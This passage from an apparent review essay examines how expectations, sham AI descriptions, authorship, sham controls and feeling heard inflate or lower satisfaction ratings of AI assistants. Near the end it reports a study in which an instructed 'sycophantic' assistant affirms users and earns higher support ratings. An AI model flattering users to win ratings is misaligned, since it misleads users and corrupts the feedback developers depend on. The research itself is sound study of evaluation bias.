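A stricter test is to have people judge output about themselves, since they should be the experts. In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017) asked people to write about three events that had affected them emotionally in the past three days. As they typed, a gauge called the E-meter moved at random after each word of more than four letters, with a slight drift in one direction. The page described the gauge as the output of an algorithm that assessed how positive or negative their writing was.

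The median accuracy rating of 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate", is a rough indication at best. The study had only 12 participants, and the researchers recruited the first four through their own contacts and used their sessions to adjust the system. The study did not compare the gauge with a working one. A gauge that drifts towards positive or negative will match a person's overall mood fairly often by luck.

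The participants' comments are more useful, because they show how someone can test a system and still be misled. One typed "father" and "trust", saw the gauge rise both times and decided it recognized positive words. Another explained a poor match by saying, "I did not give it enough to work with". Some assumed the gauge could detect feelings they had left out of their writing.

A larger study, *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), found that a system's feedback can change the feelings people would use to check it. In the experiment, 64 people saw data from a skin sensor, presented as a sign of being "alert and engaged", as a sign of stress, or without any interpretation. The interpretation significantly influenced the emotions people reported, even though they described ways they had tested the system. If someone accepts the system's account of her feelings and then uses those feelings to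 judge it, the system will seem accurate.

Output can also seem personal because it would fit almost anyone. In a classroom demonstration published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and, a week later, handed each of them a sketch supposedly based on their results. All the sketches were identical, and Forer had taken most of the sentences from an astrology book. One sentence was "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you." The students rated how well the sketch described them on a scale from 0 to 5. The average was about 4.3, and all but five students gave it at least a 4. Psychologists now call this the *Barnum effect*, after the showman P. T. Barnum.

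Many of the sentences are true of most people, so the students may have been right to accept them. Their mistake was to take a good fit as evidence that the test had revealed something about them in particular. If the trip planner told every traveller, "You like good value, but you'll pay more when comfort really matters," nearly all of them would agree, whether or not it had learned anything from their answers. The same problem could affect the values cards in Klingefjord and colleagues' study. A participant's approval of a card shows that she accepts it, but many other participants might also have approved the same card if it was broadly worded.

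### Evidence for smaller effects

Not all studies find that expectations carry over into ratings. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students use an ordinary computer mouse to click on targets of different sizes at different distances. Each student did this three times: once when the researchers made no claim of support, once when they said an AI was correcting and speeding up the cursor, and once when they said the AI was also using signals from a sensor under the student's left hand. The researchers staged a small setup error to make the deception more believable.

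Before each round, the students rated how well they expected to do on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.6 without AI and 5.6 with either the supposed cursor correction or the supposed sensor. After the task, the three conditions differed little. In the same order, workload was 39, 38 and 36 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the error rate was 9.0, 8.2 and 9.0 percent. Neither workload nor error rate differed significantly between conditions, and neither did a combined measure of speed and accuracy.

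Usability scores were 83, 83 and 73 out of 100. One statistical test showed a difference between these scores, but another, better suited to the data, did not. Some students found the sensor distracting, and if its lower score is real, the description did not raise satisfaction. The study was designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed small ones.

In the interviews afterwards, however, most students said they had noticed some AI support, and they described the supposed cursor correction as "smoother" and "faster". Nobody suspected a deception, even when asked. The students' comments were about the support itself, whereas the questionnaires had asked about effort and ease of use. Similarly, the sham descriptions in Kosch and colleagues' study changed ratings of adaptation but not of workload. Describing a feature may therefore have the most influence on answers about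 that feature. If so, when an assistant is advertised as learning from its users, ratings of "it understood me" are more likely to reflect the advertising than ratings of "it was easy to use".

In other recent experiments, a few words did change both preferences and performance. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, gave 48 people pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and chatbots. The two versions in each pair worked identically but looked different, and one was labelled "old" and the other "new". Depending on the pair, up to 77 percent of participants preferred the "new" version. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 77 percent preference means a utility difference of 1.2 points. The traveller's two trips differed by 0.8, so a label can outweigh a real difference of that size.

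The ratings changed less than the choices. The "new" label raised ratings of the search engine by up to 7.1 percent. Chatbot ratings depended on which version people preferred, with the preferred one scoring up to 11.6 percent higher. Objective measures are often less sensitive to expectation, but it can still affect them. People missed 9.7 percent fewer targets with the "new" mouse. *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024) reports that people typed better, and rated the experience more highly, when they believed they were evaluating a keyboard based on research.

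Large survey experiments suggest that the wish to please researchers is usually weak. In 2019, the political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson published tests with more than 12,000 participants. Telling some of them the hypothesis before they answered did not alter the effects the experiments measured, as *Can Humans Detect AI?* also notes. Even offering people money to answer as the researchers expected did not reliably change the results.

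This is good evidence against a common worry about experiments, but it is less reassuring about satisfaction scores. The surveys measured differences between groups, so any generosity the groups shared cancels out, but it remains in an average of 6 out of 7 for a single assistant. The respondents were also answering strangers online and weren't rating a product the researcher had made.

### When the effects are likely to be large

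Expectation and the wish to please seem to affect scores less when people can easily check the output. In Dell and colleagues' experiments, 25 of 50 students with the foreign interviewer preferred her video when the two were identical, but only 10 of 50 did when hers was visibly worse. Among the drivers, the number fell from 35 to 27. The other studies fit this pattern. Forer's students had no independent test of their personality to compare with the sketch, whereas people who use a mouse every day can feel whether it is easy to control. But these studies differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive.

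The traveller can check the price of a trip and, later, whether she made her connection, but she cannot check how much weight the assistant gives to changes of train. Her expectations can therefore most influence her answer about that weight, which is what a developer would like to learn from the score.

It also matters whether participants know who built the system. In Bangalore, the number of drivers who chose the worse video rose from 4 to 27 of 50 when the foreign interviewer claimed ownership of it, and to 18 when the local one did. A volunteer sitting next to the graduate student who wrote the software probably wants to please them, while someone rating a commercial trip planner at home may not care about pleasing its makers. Removing the graduate student would not remove expectation, since the descriptions still had an effect in Kosch and colleagues' experiments, which ran entirely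 online.

Raising expectations can also lower scores. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment in which Michalco and colleagues showed people positive, neutral or negative ratings of a game before they played it. Positive ratings led players to rate the game higher when it met their expectations, but lower when it disappointed them. The bias b can therefore be negative, so a developer can't correct for it by subtracting the same half point from every study's scores.

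### Measuring the wish to please

Some precautions are easy to take. Dell and colleagues advise interviewers to distance themselves from the design they are testing, and to ask for facts instead of opinions where possible. Politeness is less likely to affect the answer to "Which trip did you book?" than the answer to "Did you like the assistant?" *Can Humans Detect AI?* combined two other common methods. Its recruitment material gave a true but broad purpose, "how people use AI writing tools", and participants later said what they thought the study was about. Their answers identify some of those who guessed the hypothesis, though polite participants may not admit that they did.

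Evaluators can also ask people who have never used the system to guess how users would rate it, an approach that goes back to Orne. *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* used a version of this for a virtual reality illusion in which people feel that a virtual body is their own. Participants only imagined the experiment, yet their answers fit its hypothesis. For the trip planner, evaluators could show outsiders the advertisement and the rating form. If the outsiders guess an average of 5.9 and real users give 5.8, the users might have learned their answer from the advertisement, or they might have had an experience that matched it. A close match is therefore a reason to doubt the score, but it can't confirm that the score came from the advertisement.

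In 2018, the economists Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth published a more precise method. They tell one group that they expect people who see these instructions to give higher answers than they normally would, tell another group the same about lower answers, and measure how far the answers move. If these messages affect answers at least as strongly as any cues already in the study, the average answer people would give without such pressure lies between the two groups' averages.

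Suppose the makers of the trip planner apply this to an old and a new version. Without any message, the new version averages 5.8 and the old one 5.2, a difference of 0.6 points. With the messages, the new version's average ranges from 5.6 to 5.9 and the old one's from 5.1 to 5.4. In the worst case, people were being generous to the new version and harsh to the old one. The true difference would then be

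5.6 − 5.4 = 0.2.

The new version would still be ahead, so the wish to please the researcher could not explain its whole lead. That wish could have explained the whole lead if the old version's range had reached 5.7.

De Quidt and colleagues applied the method to 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money with another person and working for pay. The two messages moved the averages apart by about 0.13 standard deviations, which would be only about 0.16 points on a satisfaction scale with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Stronger messages, which told people they would be doing the researchers a favor, moved the answers several times as far. The estimated effect in a real evaluation therefore depends on which messages best resemble the pressure people face there, and an interview with the system's maker may well be closer to the stronger messages.

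The method also assumes that participants can adjust their answers when they know what the researchers want. Someone who gives an assistant a 6 to be kind, but thinks it deserves a 4, can do this. The method fails for the student who sincerely saw a better frame rate, because telling him what the researchers expect need not change what he believes he saw. To measure the bias that comes from expectation, evaluators have to compare a working system with a sham described in the same way.

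## Do people overrate a system they helped to teach or control?

Before the traveller gave her 6, she answered the assistant's questions and may have moved a slider to show that price mattered more to her than comfort. People tend to value a thing more because they helped to make it, which psychologists call the *IKEA effect*. If this also applies to helping to teach an assistant, her score partly reflects her own contribution, and she might have given the same 6 to an assistant that had drawn the wrong conclusions from her answers.

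### Boxes, origami and Lego

Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011), in *The IKEA effect*, named the effect after the furniture company and tested it in four experiments. In the first, 52 students either assembled a plain black storage box or inspected a finished one. Each student then stated the most they would pay for the box, and the researchers drew a random price. Students who had stated at least that price bought the box for the price drawn. Students who overstated their limit could end up paying more than the box was worth to them, and those who understated it could miss a bargain, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

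The builders bid 78 cents on average, and the others bid 48 cents. Both groups had the same box, but the builders also liked it more, rating it 3.8 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.5 for the others. Even the builders' average was slightly below the middle of the scale. This rating is the closest these experiments come to a satisfaction score.

The second experiment compared builders' opinions with those of other people. Participants who folded a paper frog or crane bid 23 cents for it, while people who hadn't folded anything bid only 5 cents for the same pieces. A third group bid 27 cents for origami by experienced folders, so the beginners valued their own work almost as highly as others valued an expert's. In a small check, 14 more students folded cranes, bid 19 cents for them and guessed that the average student would bid 21. They seem to have thought the cranes were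 worth the money, rather than just wanting a souvenir, so asking raters to be objective might not remove the effect.

In the third experiment, 118 students worked in pairs with small Lego sets, such as a helicopter or a duck. Each student bid on their own set and on their partner's, and the higher bidder for each set took it home.

| What the students did | Average bid on own set | Average bid on partner's set |
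|---|---|---|
| Received the sets ready-made | $0.32 | $0.26 |
| Built the sets | $0.84 | $0.42 |
| Built the sets, then took them apart | $0.43 | $0.29 |

Only the students who built their sets and left them intact bid significantly more for their own set than for their partner's. The students who took their sets apart had spent more time on them and could easily have rebuilt them.

In the last experiment, 39 students assembled a storage box, but some had to stop before the final two steps. Those who finished bid $1.46 on average, and those who stopped early bid $0.59. This comparison is less clean than the one with Lego, because an unfinished box is also a slightly worse product. Still, both results fit the researchers' conclusion that people value their work more only if they complete it. A trip planner usually asks for a rating after a booking, so most people who rate it have completed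 their task.

### Why making something might raise its value

One proposed cause is *effort justification*. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when they have worked hard for something that seems worthless, and they can reduce the discomfort by deciding it is worth more. In a 1959 experiment, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills had women go through a severe initiation, a mild one or none before joining a discussion group. Those given the severe initiation liked the group most, although the discussion was dull.

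Effort alone can't explain the Lego results, since the students who built their sets and took them apart did the most work. Ownership alone is also a poor explanation. People often value things more once they own them, but students given a ready-made set bid only six cents more for it than for their partner's. Norton and colleagues suggest that effort must end in a success that makes people feel competent. They pursued this idea in a later paper, *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect*.

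If effort justification were the main cause, a longer and more tedious set of questions could raise the trip planner's scores. If competence matters more, scores should rise when the traveller feels she has planned a good trip herself.

### Separating authorship from preference fit

People who design a product for themselves may also value it because it suits them better. Several companies let customers design T-shirts or watches online, and researchers had mostly attributed the higher prices customers pay for these products to a better fit with their preferences. Franke, Schreier and Kaiser (2010), in *The “I Designed It Myself” Effect in Mass Customization*, tested whether customers value a product more for having designed it themselves, even when the fit stays the same.

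They randomly divided 114 students into three groups and used the same T-shirt design for all of them:

- The first group saw the design on a poster and bid on the shirt. The average bid was €4.75.
- The second group spent about 23 minutes reproducing the design with an online tool, then bid on the shirt they had designed. They bid €6.85.
- The third group also reproduced the design, but then bid on the ready-made shirt from the poster. They bid €5.26.

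The shirts looked identical and students were assigned to groups at random, so the shirts should have matched students' preferences equally well in each group, on average. The third group was as familiar with the design as the second, received as much attention from the researchers and enjoyed the task equally. Familiarity, attention and enjoyment could therefore explain at most the €0.51 difference between the first and third groups, which was small enough to be due to chance. The other €1.59 depended on whether the shirt counted as the student's own work. Each group had fewer than 40 students, so the size of this difference is uncertain, but the experiment isolates authorship unusually well.

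Franke and colleagues then repeated the comparison with 129 students, using an attractive design and a less attractive one. Reproducing the design raised the average bid from €5.35 to €10.25 for the attractive one, but only from €5.24 to €7.18 for the other. Authorship therefore added more value when the design suited people better.

This complicates the earlier equation, score = f + b + e, in which the bias b was the same for everyone and did not depend on preference fit. A bias that grows with fit will not cancel out when a developer compares a good assistant with a bad one, and may make the difference easier to see. Bids on the two ready-made shirts differed by €0.11, while bids on the two that students had reproduced differed by €3.07. The ranking was right in both cases, but the second gap would exaggerate how much better the attractive design suited people who had no part in making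 it.

When people design freely, authorship and preference fit usually increase together. In another of the experiments, students either designed the graphics for a pair of skis or chose from 28 professional designs. The designers bid €74 for their graphics and the others €46. The designers also reported better preference fit (5.5 compared with 4.2 out of 7) and more pride (3.9 compared with 1.3). Preference fit and pride both helped to explain the bids, but how exhausting and time-consuming people found the process did not, which is further evidence against effort as the main cause. In *Why Customers Value Mass-customized Products*, Franke and Schreier (2010) found that enjoyment also mattered when 186 people designed scarves and bid on them.

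Students also bid more when they had more freedom over the design. Those who could draw on a watch face and upload pictures bid €30 for their design, compared with €19 for those who could only choose among preset colors, faces and numerals. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for preference fit and effort. They suggest that people who only state their preferences and leave the design to software may not feel that they created the product at all. A recommender system, which predicts what someone will like, might remove the feeling altogether. The traveller is in roughly this position if she answers five questions and the assistant plans her trip.

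The extra value is also not clearly a mistake. Franke and colleagues give the example of an amateur painter who proudly displays a picture for years. The painter may have overestimated its quality, or may correctly value having a picture they painted. Even on informed reflection, the traveller might likewise want a holiday she planned herself. Her satisfaction would then be a real benefit of the planner, but it would still be poor evidence that the assistant had learned how much she dislikes changing trains.

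### Controls that do nothing

People can also influence a system just by adjusting a setting. In *The illusion of control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues studied settings for a social media feed, including some that worked and some that changed the feed at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a setting to adjust, whether or not it worked. When the results didn't match their expectations, they often took responsibility for the mismatch. According to a later paper by some of the same researchers, a sham slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a scale from 1 to 7.

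That later paper, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, tested four possible explanations:

- **Expectations:** People who expect a slider to improve the feed use it, feel that they have controlled the feed and therefore like it more.
- **Clicking:** People have learned to associate clicking on things with satisfaction, so any click that changes the screen will please them.
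- **Sovereignty:** People like having a control available even if they never touch it.
- **Randomness:** A shuffled feed is more varied and surprising than a chronological one, so the sham slider really does improve it.

The researchers analyzed data from 762 people in a probability sample of US adults, which represents the population much better than volunteers do. Each person browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a slider that selected posts by popularity, and others had an identical slider that only showed different parts of a shuffled feed. To test the clicking explanation, the researchers gave a third group a button that swapped the first two threads. The remaining participants had no control and saw either a chronological or a shuffled feed, which tested the randomness explanation.

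Average satisfaction was similar in all five groups. The largest difference, between the working slider and the shuffled feed without a control, was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, and the true difference is very unlikely to exceed 0.45. The sham slider's effect was even smaller. One reason is that only about three in ten people with a control used it.

People who used a slider, working or sham, were probably slightly more satisfied. Using the sham slider raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8 to 12 percent, and people who felt more in control tended to be more satisfied. This is what the expectations explanation predicts. The swap button and the shuffled feed made little difference, which is evidence against the clicking and randomness explanations. People who had a slider but didn't use it were no more satisfied, which is evidence against the sovereignty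 explanation.

Follow-up experiments with people who used their own Twitter accounts gave similar results. However, people who ignored the slider still felt more in control than people without one, but were no more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues suggest that "I felt in control" may have meant either that a person could change the feed or that they had changed it. A question about control on the trip planner's form might be ambiguous in the same way.

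These tests did not rule out the expectations explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers did not ask people what they expected, because asking might have changed their expectations. They also assigned people to have a slider but could not make them use it. The people who chose to use it may have differed in other ways, and statistical adjustments can remove only the differences that researchers measure. If the explanation is right, much of the apparent effect of control is an expectation effect like the one found with sham AI descriptions.

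Hsu and colleagues also suggest a possible reason why the original effect was so much larger. In the 2018 study, the feed showed ten posts at a time, so moving the slider let people see posts they would otherwise have missed. In the 2025 study, participants could find more posts by scrolling. The original sham slider may therefore have been useful even though it did not do what its label said. Similarly, a sham trip planner that ignores the traveller's answers but shows her ten new trips after each one would be a poor placebo, because the extra trips could help her find a better one.

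Other evidence also suggests that the effect of control depends on the setting. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the controls on real social media platforms had little effect on satisfaction, and that people often scrolled quickly to find what they wanted. *Configuration and control in social media systems* (Vaccaro, 2020) reports that being able to appeal content removals did not make people see a platform as fairer or more trustworthy.

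### When teaching lowers ratings

Teaching a system can also make people think less of it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) had 153 people review 90 photographs in which an AI had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves and made mistakes in 18 of the photographs.

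One group corrected the system's mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. They learned that the system would use their corrections to improve, and they waited 45 seconds after each of the first two rounds while it supposedly did so. The other group only marked the system's result for each photograph as right or wrong, and believed that their answers would go to the researchers. In both groups, the researchers had set the system's accuracy in advance to rise from 70 to 90 percent over three rounds, stay at 80 percent, or fall from 90 to 70 percent.

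People who corrected the system gave lower estimates of its accuracy and trusted it less, even when it improved. The differences were modest, with the task accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected people to trust the system more if it improved after their corrections and less if it did not. That would have resembled the voice effect, the tendency to judge a process as fairer after having a say in it. The researchers suggest that people remembered the mistakes better because they had spent time fixing them, or that they resented the extra work.

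The experiment changed two things at once, since the people who made corrections also believed the system was learning from them. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, separated the two factors by adding people who corrected the boxes without expecting an update, and people who expected an update but only marked photographs as right or wrong. The new analysis covered 107 people, some from the original study, and the system's accuracy was always 80 percent.

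Believing that the system was learning did not significantly change any of the ratings. People who corrected the boxes were more likely to say that the system had got worse over time. The paper's abstract also reports that feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy. However, neither difference was statistically significant in this experiment, though the one for accuracy came very close. The evidence that teaching lowers ratings therefore comes mainly from the 2020 study.

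Two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a system that decided whether passages came from a history or a computer science textbook. It listed the five words that most influenced each decision. Some people gave no feedback, others corrected the decisions and rated the words, and a third group also replaced the words with their own choices. The type of feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy.

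The researchers think the kind of feedback explains the difference. A face is either in the photograph or not, so people who correct a box are fixing an obvious mistake. People can reasonably disagree about which words best identify a history book, so choosing them may feel more like explaining how they think. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways, such as using text instead of images, so they cannot show that subjectivity was the cause.

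If the idea is right, it matters what the traveller has to correct. Telling the assistant that she would rather read than change trains is closer to choosing the words, while telling it for the third time that her sister lives in Lyon, not London, is closer to fixing the boxes.

In the textbook experiments, people in all groups also thought, on average, that the system became more accurate over the three rounds, although its true accuracy stayed at 80 percent. This was true even of the people who gave no feedback and had no reason to think the system was learning. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people gradually came to accept its reasoning. A trip planner's scores might also rise over several sessions because the traveller has got used to its proposals, even if it has learned nothing more about her.

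### Who owns text written with AI?

*Psychological ownership* is the feeling that something is one's own, whether or not one legally owns it. *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (Joshi and Vogel, 2024) examines how much a person has to contribute to a piece of writing to feel this way about it. Participants produced four stories of 150 to 200 words each. They wrote one alone, and the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the other three from their prompts, which had to be at least 3, 50 or 150 words long.

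Joshi and Vogel analyzed ratings from 31 people, who scored their sense of ownership of stories from 1 to 7. The average was 1.8 with the shortest prompts, 3.9 with medium ones, 4.6 with the longest, and 6.3 for stories people had written alone. Even when their prompts were about as long as the story, people felt it was less their own than a story they had written alone. In a second experiment with still longer prompts, the increase in ownership levelled off.

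Longer prompts took more thought, but they also led to stories closer to what the person had written. The greater sense of ownership might therefore come from the work, from the closer match with the person's ideas, or from both. Franke and colleagues could separate these explanations in their T-shirt study because everyone reproduced the same design, but the writers were free to make up their own stories.

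People may also disown a result they only approved. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one task done with AI that felt like their own and one that did not. One person wrote about a task that did not feel like their own, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." People tended to feel ownership when they had led the work, rewritten it or gone through several versions with the AI. They could feel it even for things they could not have made alone, such as illustrations for a children's book. The survey had only 52 complete responses, mostly from heavy users of AI, so it is more useful for finding ideas than for estimating how common these feelings are.

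Some of these people had also customized the AI, for example with samples of their writing and instructions about tone, and several had come to see it as their own. Feeling ownership of the AI is closer to feeling ownership of a learned objective than of a piece of text. But it is unclear whether personalization generally has this effect, since *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) reports that personalized AI undermined people's sense of ownership in writing.

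This does not mean that feeling less ownership makes people less satisfied. Someone may be delighted that an AI wrote a routine email and not want to call it their own. Many travellers may feel the same way about having a system look up train times.

### From products to learned objectives

Researchers have shown the IKEA effect most clearly for small products that people have finished making. In the T-shirt experiments, it also appeared for designs made on a screen, and it did not depend on the designs matching people's preferences better. Applying it to a trip planner requires assuming that answering questions is enough like making something to produce the effect, and that pride in the result carries over to ratings of what the assistant has learned. None of these experiments tested both assumptions.

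The closest evidence is mixed. Honeycutt and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a system that recommended academic papers, in which people who could adjust its weights judged the same recommendations to be more relevant. Setting the weights directly teaches an objective, so this looks like an IKEA effect. But Honeycutt and colleagues warn that in such studies, people may prefer a system with controls because the controls improve its output. In their own 2026 experiment with photographs, where nothing improved, people who believed they were teaching the system did not rate it more highly than others did.

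The likely bias therefore depends on what the planner asks the traveller to do. If she arranges the stops on a map and sees a finished route that she regards as her own, she may well overrate it. If she answers a few questions and accepts the first proposal, she may feel little ownership. If she has to keep correcting mistakes, she may underrate a planner that is learning well. When developers compare a planner that involves its users with one that doesn't, they can't assume that involvement inflates the scores, or know whether to adjust them up or down.

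## Do people rate a system higher because they feel heard?

People can like being consulted even when it doesn't affect the result. The trip planner asked the traveller what mattered to her before it proposed anything, and she may have given it a 6 partly because it asked. This would be a form of the voice effect, in which having a say makes a process seem fairer.

### Speaking after the decision

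Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published a well-known test of the effect in 1990. They gave 179 students a task for which an experimenter set a goal. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, others only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and the rest not at all. The students who spoke beforehand judged the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still judged it fairer than those who never spoke.

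Students who spoke beforehand could hope to influence the goal, so they may have valued the control. Lind and colleagues measured how much control the students felt they had and found that it explained only part of the voice effect. A common explanation for the rest is that people take being asked as a sign of respect.

A trip planner's questions could work the same way. Suppose the planner asks a traveller five questions and then proposes the cheapest trip, as it would have done anyway. She believes her answers counted, so she has even more reason to be pleased than the students who knew they had spoken too late.

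Fairness and satisfaction are different, however, and the wording of the question seems to matter. In their review *An integrative framework*, Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) report that a fair outcome influences people's satisfaction with the result of a decision more than a fair procedure does, while a fair procedure has more influence on their opinion of the institution that made it. In a 1985 study by Tyler, Rasinski and McGraw, the fairness of the outcome explained almost twice as much of the variation in satisfaction with outcomes as the fairness of the procedure did. If software is similar, the voice effect should influence answers to "How satisfied are you with this trip?" less than answers to "How good is this assistant?" or agreement with "it understood me," which is also a judgment of the assistant.

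Voice can also lower satisfaction. Researchers have described a *frustration effect*, in which people who are consulted and then see their views ignored are more dissatisfied than people who were never consulted. If the traveller asks for no more than one change of train and gets three proposals with two changes each, she may be angrier because she was asked. The voice effect is therefore most likely to inflate scores when users can't tell whether their answers made a difference.

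### Feeling understood by a partner

Psychologists who study close relationships use a more precise term for feeling heard, *perceived responsiveness*. *Responsiveness in romantic partners' interactions* (2023) defines it as the degree to which people who have confided in a partner believe that the partner understood them, validated their position and cared about their well-being. Reis (2007) proposed it in *Steps toward the ripening of relationship science* as a theme that could unite research on many kinds of relationships.

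Someone who feels heard may believe that their partner understands them, validates them and cares about them. Only the first belief is about what the partner has learned, and it can be wrong. A loyal friend can validate someone's side of a quarrel, and care a great deal about them, without understanding what the quarrel was about.

*Intimacy as an interpersonal process* (Laurenceau, Barrett and Pietromonaco, 1998) tested a theory of how seeing someone as responsive leads to closeness. People filled in a short diary form after each of their social interactions for one or two weeks. They felt closer to the other person when they had revealed more about themselves, partly because they then saw that person as more responsive. Revealing emotions mattered more than revealing facts. People mostly give a trip planner facts, such as dates and budgets, so it may benefit less from this process than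 a chatbot they consult about a divorce.

Feeling understood can also change how people judge what they have given up. In *Perceived partner responsiveness fosters more positive appraisals of relational sacrifices*, Visserman and colleagues (2022) found that people who saw their partner as more responsive regarded their own sacrifices as less burdensome and regretted them less. If software has a similar effect, a traveller who feels understood might mind a compromise less, such as an extra change of train. She would then rate the same trip higher, as well as the assistant. But the study concerned sacrifices for a loved partner, and the effect may not carry over to a booking website.

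### ELIZA

A program can make people feel understood without understanding them. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that held typed conversations by following simple rules. It searched each sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it and put one of the pieces into a ready-made reply. For example, a rule could turn "I am ..." into "How long have you been ...", whatever the missing words meant. Weizenbaum compared this to the reply of a foreigner who understood only the words "I am" but wanted to seem sympathetic.

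The program's main script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can ask naive questions without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum wrote that this assumption helps the speaker "to maintain his sense of being heard and understood". The speaker also credits the listener with knowledge and insight to explain the replies, and so supplies much of the apparent understanding.

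ELIZA could even seem to remember. It stored some of the user's sentences containing "my" and returned to one of them when a later sentence contained no keyword. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types only "Bullies", and the program asks whether this has anything to do with a boyfriend mentioned several lines earlier. It asks this only because "Bullies" contains no keyword, though the question reads like an insight. A trip planner could likewise write "You told me earlier that you dislike changing trains" above a list of trips ranked only by price.

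Weizenbaum reported that some users were hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, but he did not ask users for ratings. ELIZA therefore shows that it is easy to make users feel heard, but not how much that feeling would raise a score.

### Replies from a person and from an AI

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) directly measured how heard people felt. They asked 501 people to describe a complicated situation in their lives and rate how strongly they felt six emotions about it. Each person then received a written reply from either another participant or Microsoft's Bing Chat. The two kinds of reply were similar in length. The researchers also varied the label, so some people who read a reply by Bing Chat believed that a human had written it, and vice versa. About 455 people rated the reply they received.

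cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a course page on statistics that reanalyzes the published data, gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Rating | AI wrote it | Human wrote it | Labelled AI | Labelled human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I felt heard | 5.74 | 5.17 | 5.13 | 5.81 |
| The responder understood me | 5.79 | 5.07 | 5.09 | 5.80 |
| The reply was accurate | 5.92 | 5.24 | 5.44 | 5.75 |
| I felt connected to the responder | 4.71 | 4.07 | 3.94 | 4.88 |

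The AI's replies made people feel more heard, but people felt less heard when they believed an AI had written the reply. Wakslak pointed out in a news release from USC (2024), the researchers' university, that the two effects were about the same size, so they roughly cancelled out when the labels were accurate. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* also stresses that people felt equally heard by the AI and by humans when the labels were accurate.

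The most important row for satisfaction scores is "The responder understood me". The label changed this rating by 0.7 points, although it could not have changed how well the writer understood anyone. It changed the accuracy rating by only 0.3 points. The accuracy questions covered things people could check by rereading the reply, such as whether it correctly summarized what they had said, but people could not check what the responder had understood. Expectations seem to affect ratings more when people can't check the answer, and this may be another example.

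The size of the label effect depended on what people already thought of AI. A human label raised the feeling of being heard by about 0.9 points among people with a neutral opinion of Bing Chat, but the analysis implies an increase of less than 0.1 among those who rated Bing Chat 2 on a scale from −3 to 3. Two groups of users could therefore score the same system differently just because one likes AI more.

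*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* also found a label effect. About 1,050 people rated medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI or both. They rated it as more empathic and more reliable when the label named only a human, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation on each measure. The label made no difference to how easy they found the advice to understand, which they could judge for themselves.

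The AI's higher ratings in Yin and colleagues' experiment probably reflected some real understanding. The AI and the human responders had also estimated how strongly each person felt six emotions. On a scale from 1 to 7, the AI's estimates were off by about 1.3 points on average and the humans' by about 1.5. The AI was more accurate about sadness, fear, disgust and happiness, equally accurate about anger, and not reliably better about surprise.

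But the AI's replies also differed in style. According to *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), 1,449 other people later rated the replies on qualities including emotional and practical support. The AI's replies scored higher than the humans' for emotional support (5.8 vs. 4.6) and lower for practical support (3.3 vs. 4.3). People therefore felt more heard by replies that offered less practical help. The human responders were strangers recruited online, so the comparison is weak evidence about friends or counsellors.

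### Five studies of an affirming assistant

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough research on this question, with five studies and 3,075 participants. The researchers gave the same language model, a 2024 version of GPT-4o, different instructions. The affirming version, which they call sycophantic, agreed with users and supported their views. The neutral version presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and a second step removed any validating language from its replies. Some studies also included a challenging version that questioned users' views.

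In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how important various kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI. They did not have a conversation with either. People rated emotional support (understanding and care) and esteem support (validation and recognition of their strengths) as much more important when it came from a person. They rated informational support, such as practical advice and new perspectives, as equally important from both.

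In the second study, 391 people discussed their situation with the affirming or the neutral version and then rated the support they had received. The affirming version scored higher on three of the four kinds of support. The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure known as Cohen's d:

| Kind of support | Advantage of the affirming version |
|---|---|
| Emotional | 0.54 |
| Esteem | 0.73 |
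| Certainty about what to do next | 0.39 |
| Informational | 0.07 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.54 standard deviations means the average user of the affirming version felt more emotionally supported than about 70 percent of users of the neutral one. The difference in informational support could easily be due to chance, although a study this size could have missed a real difference of up to about a quarter of a standard deviation.

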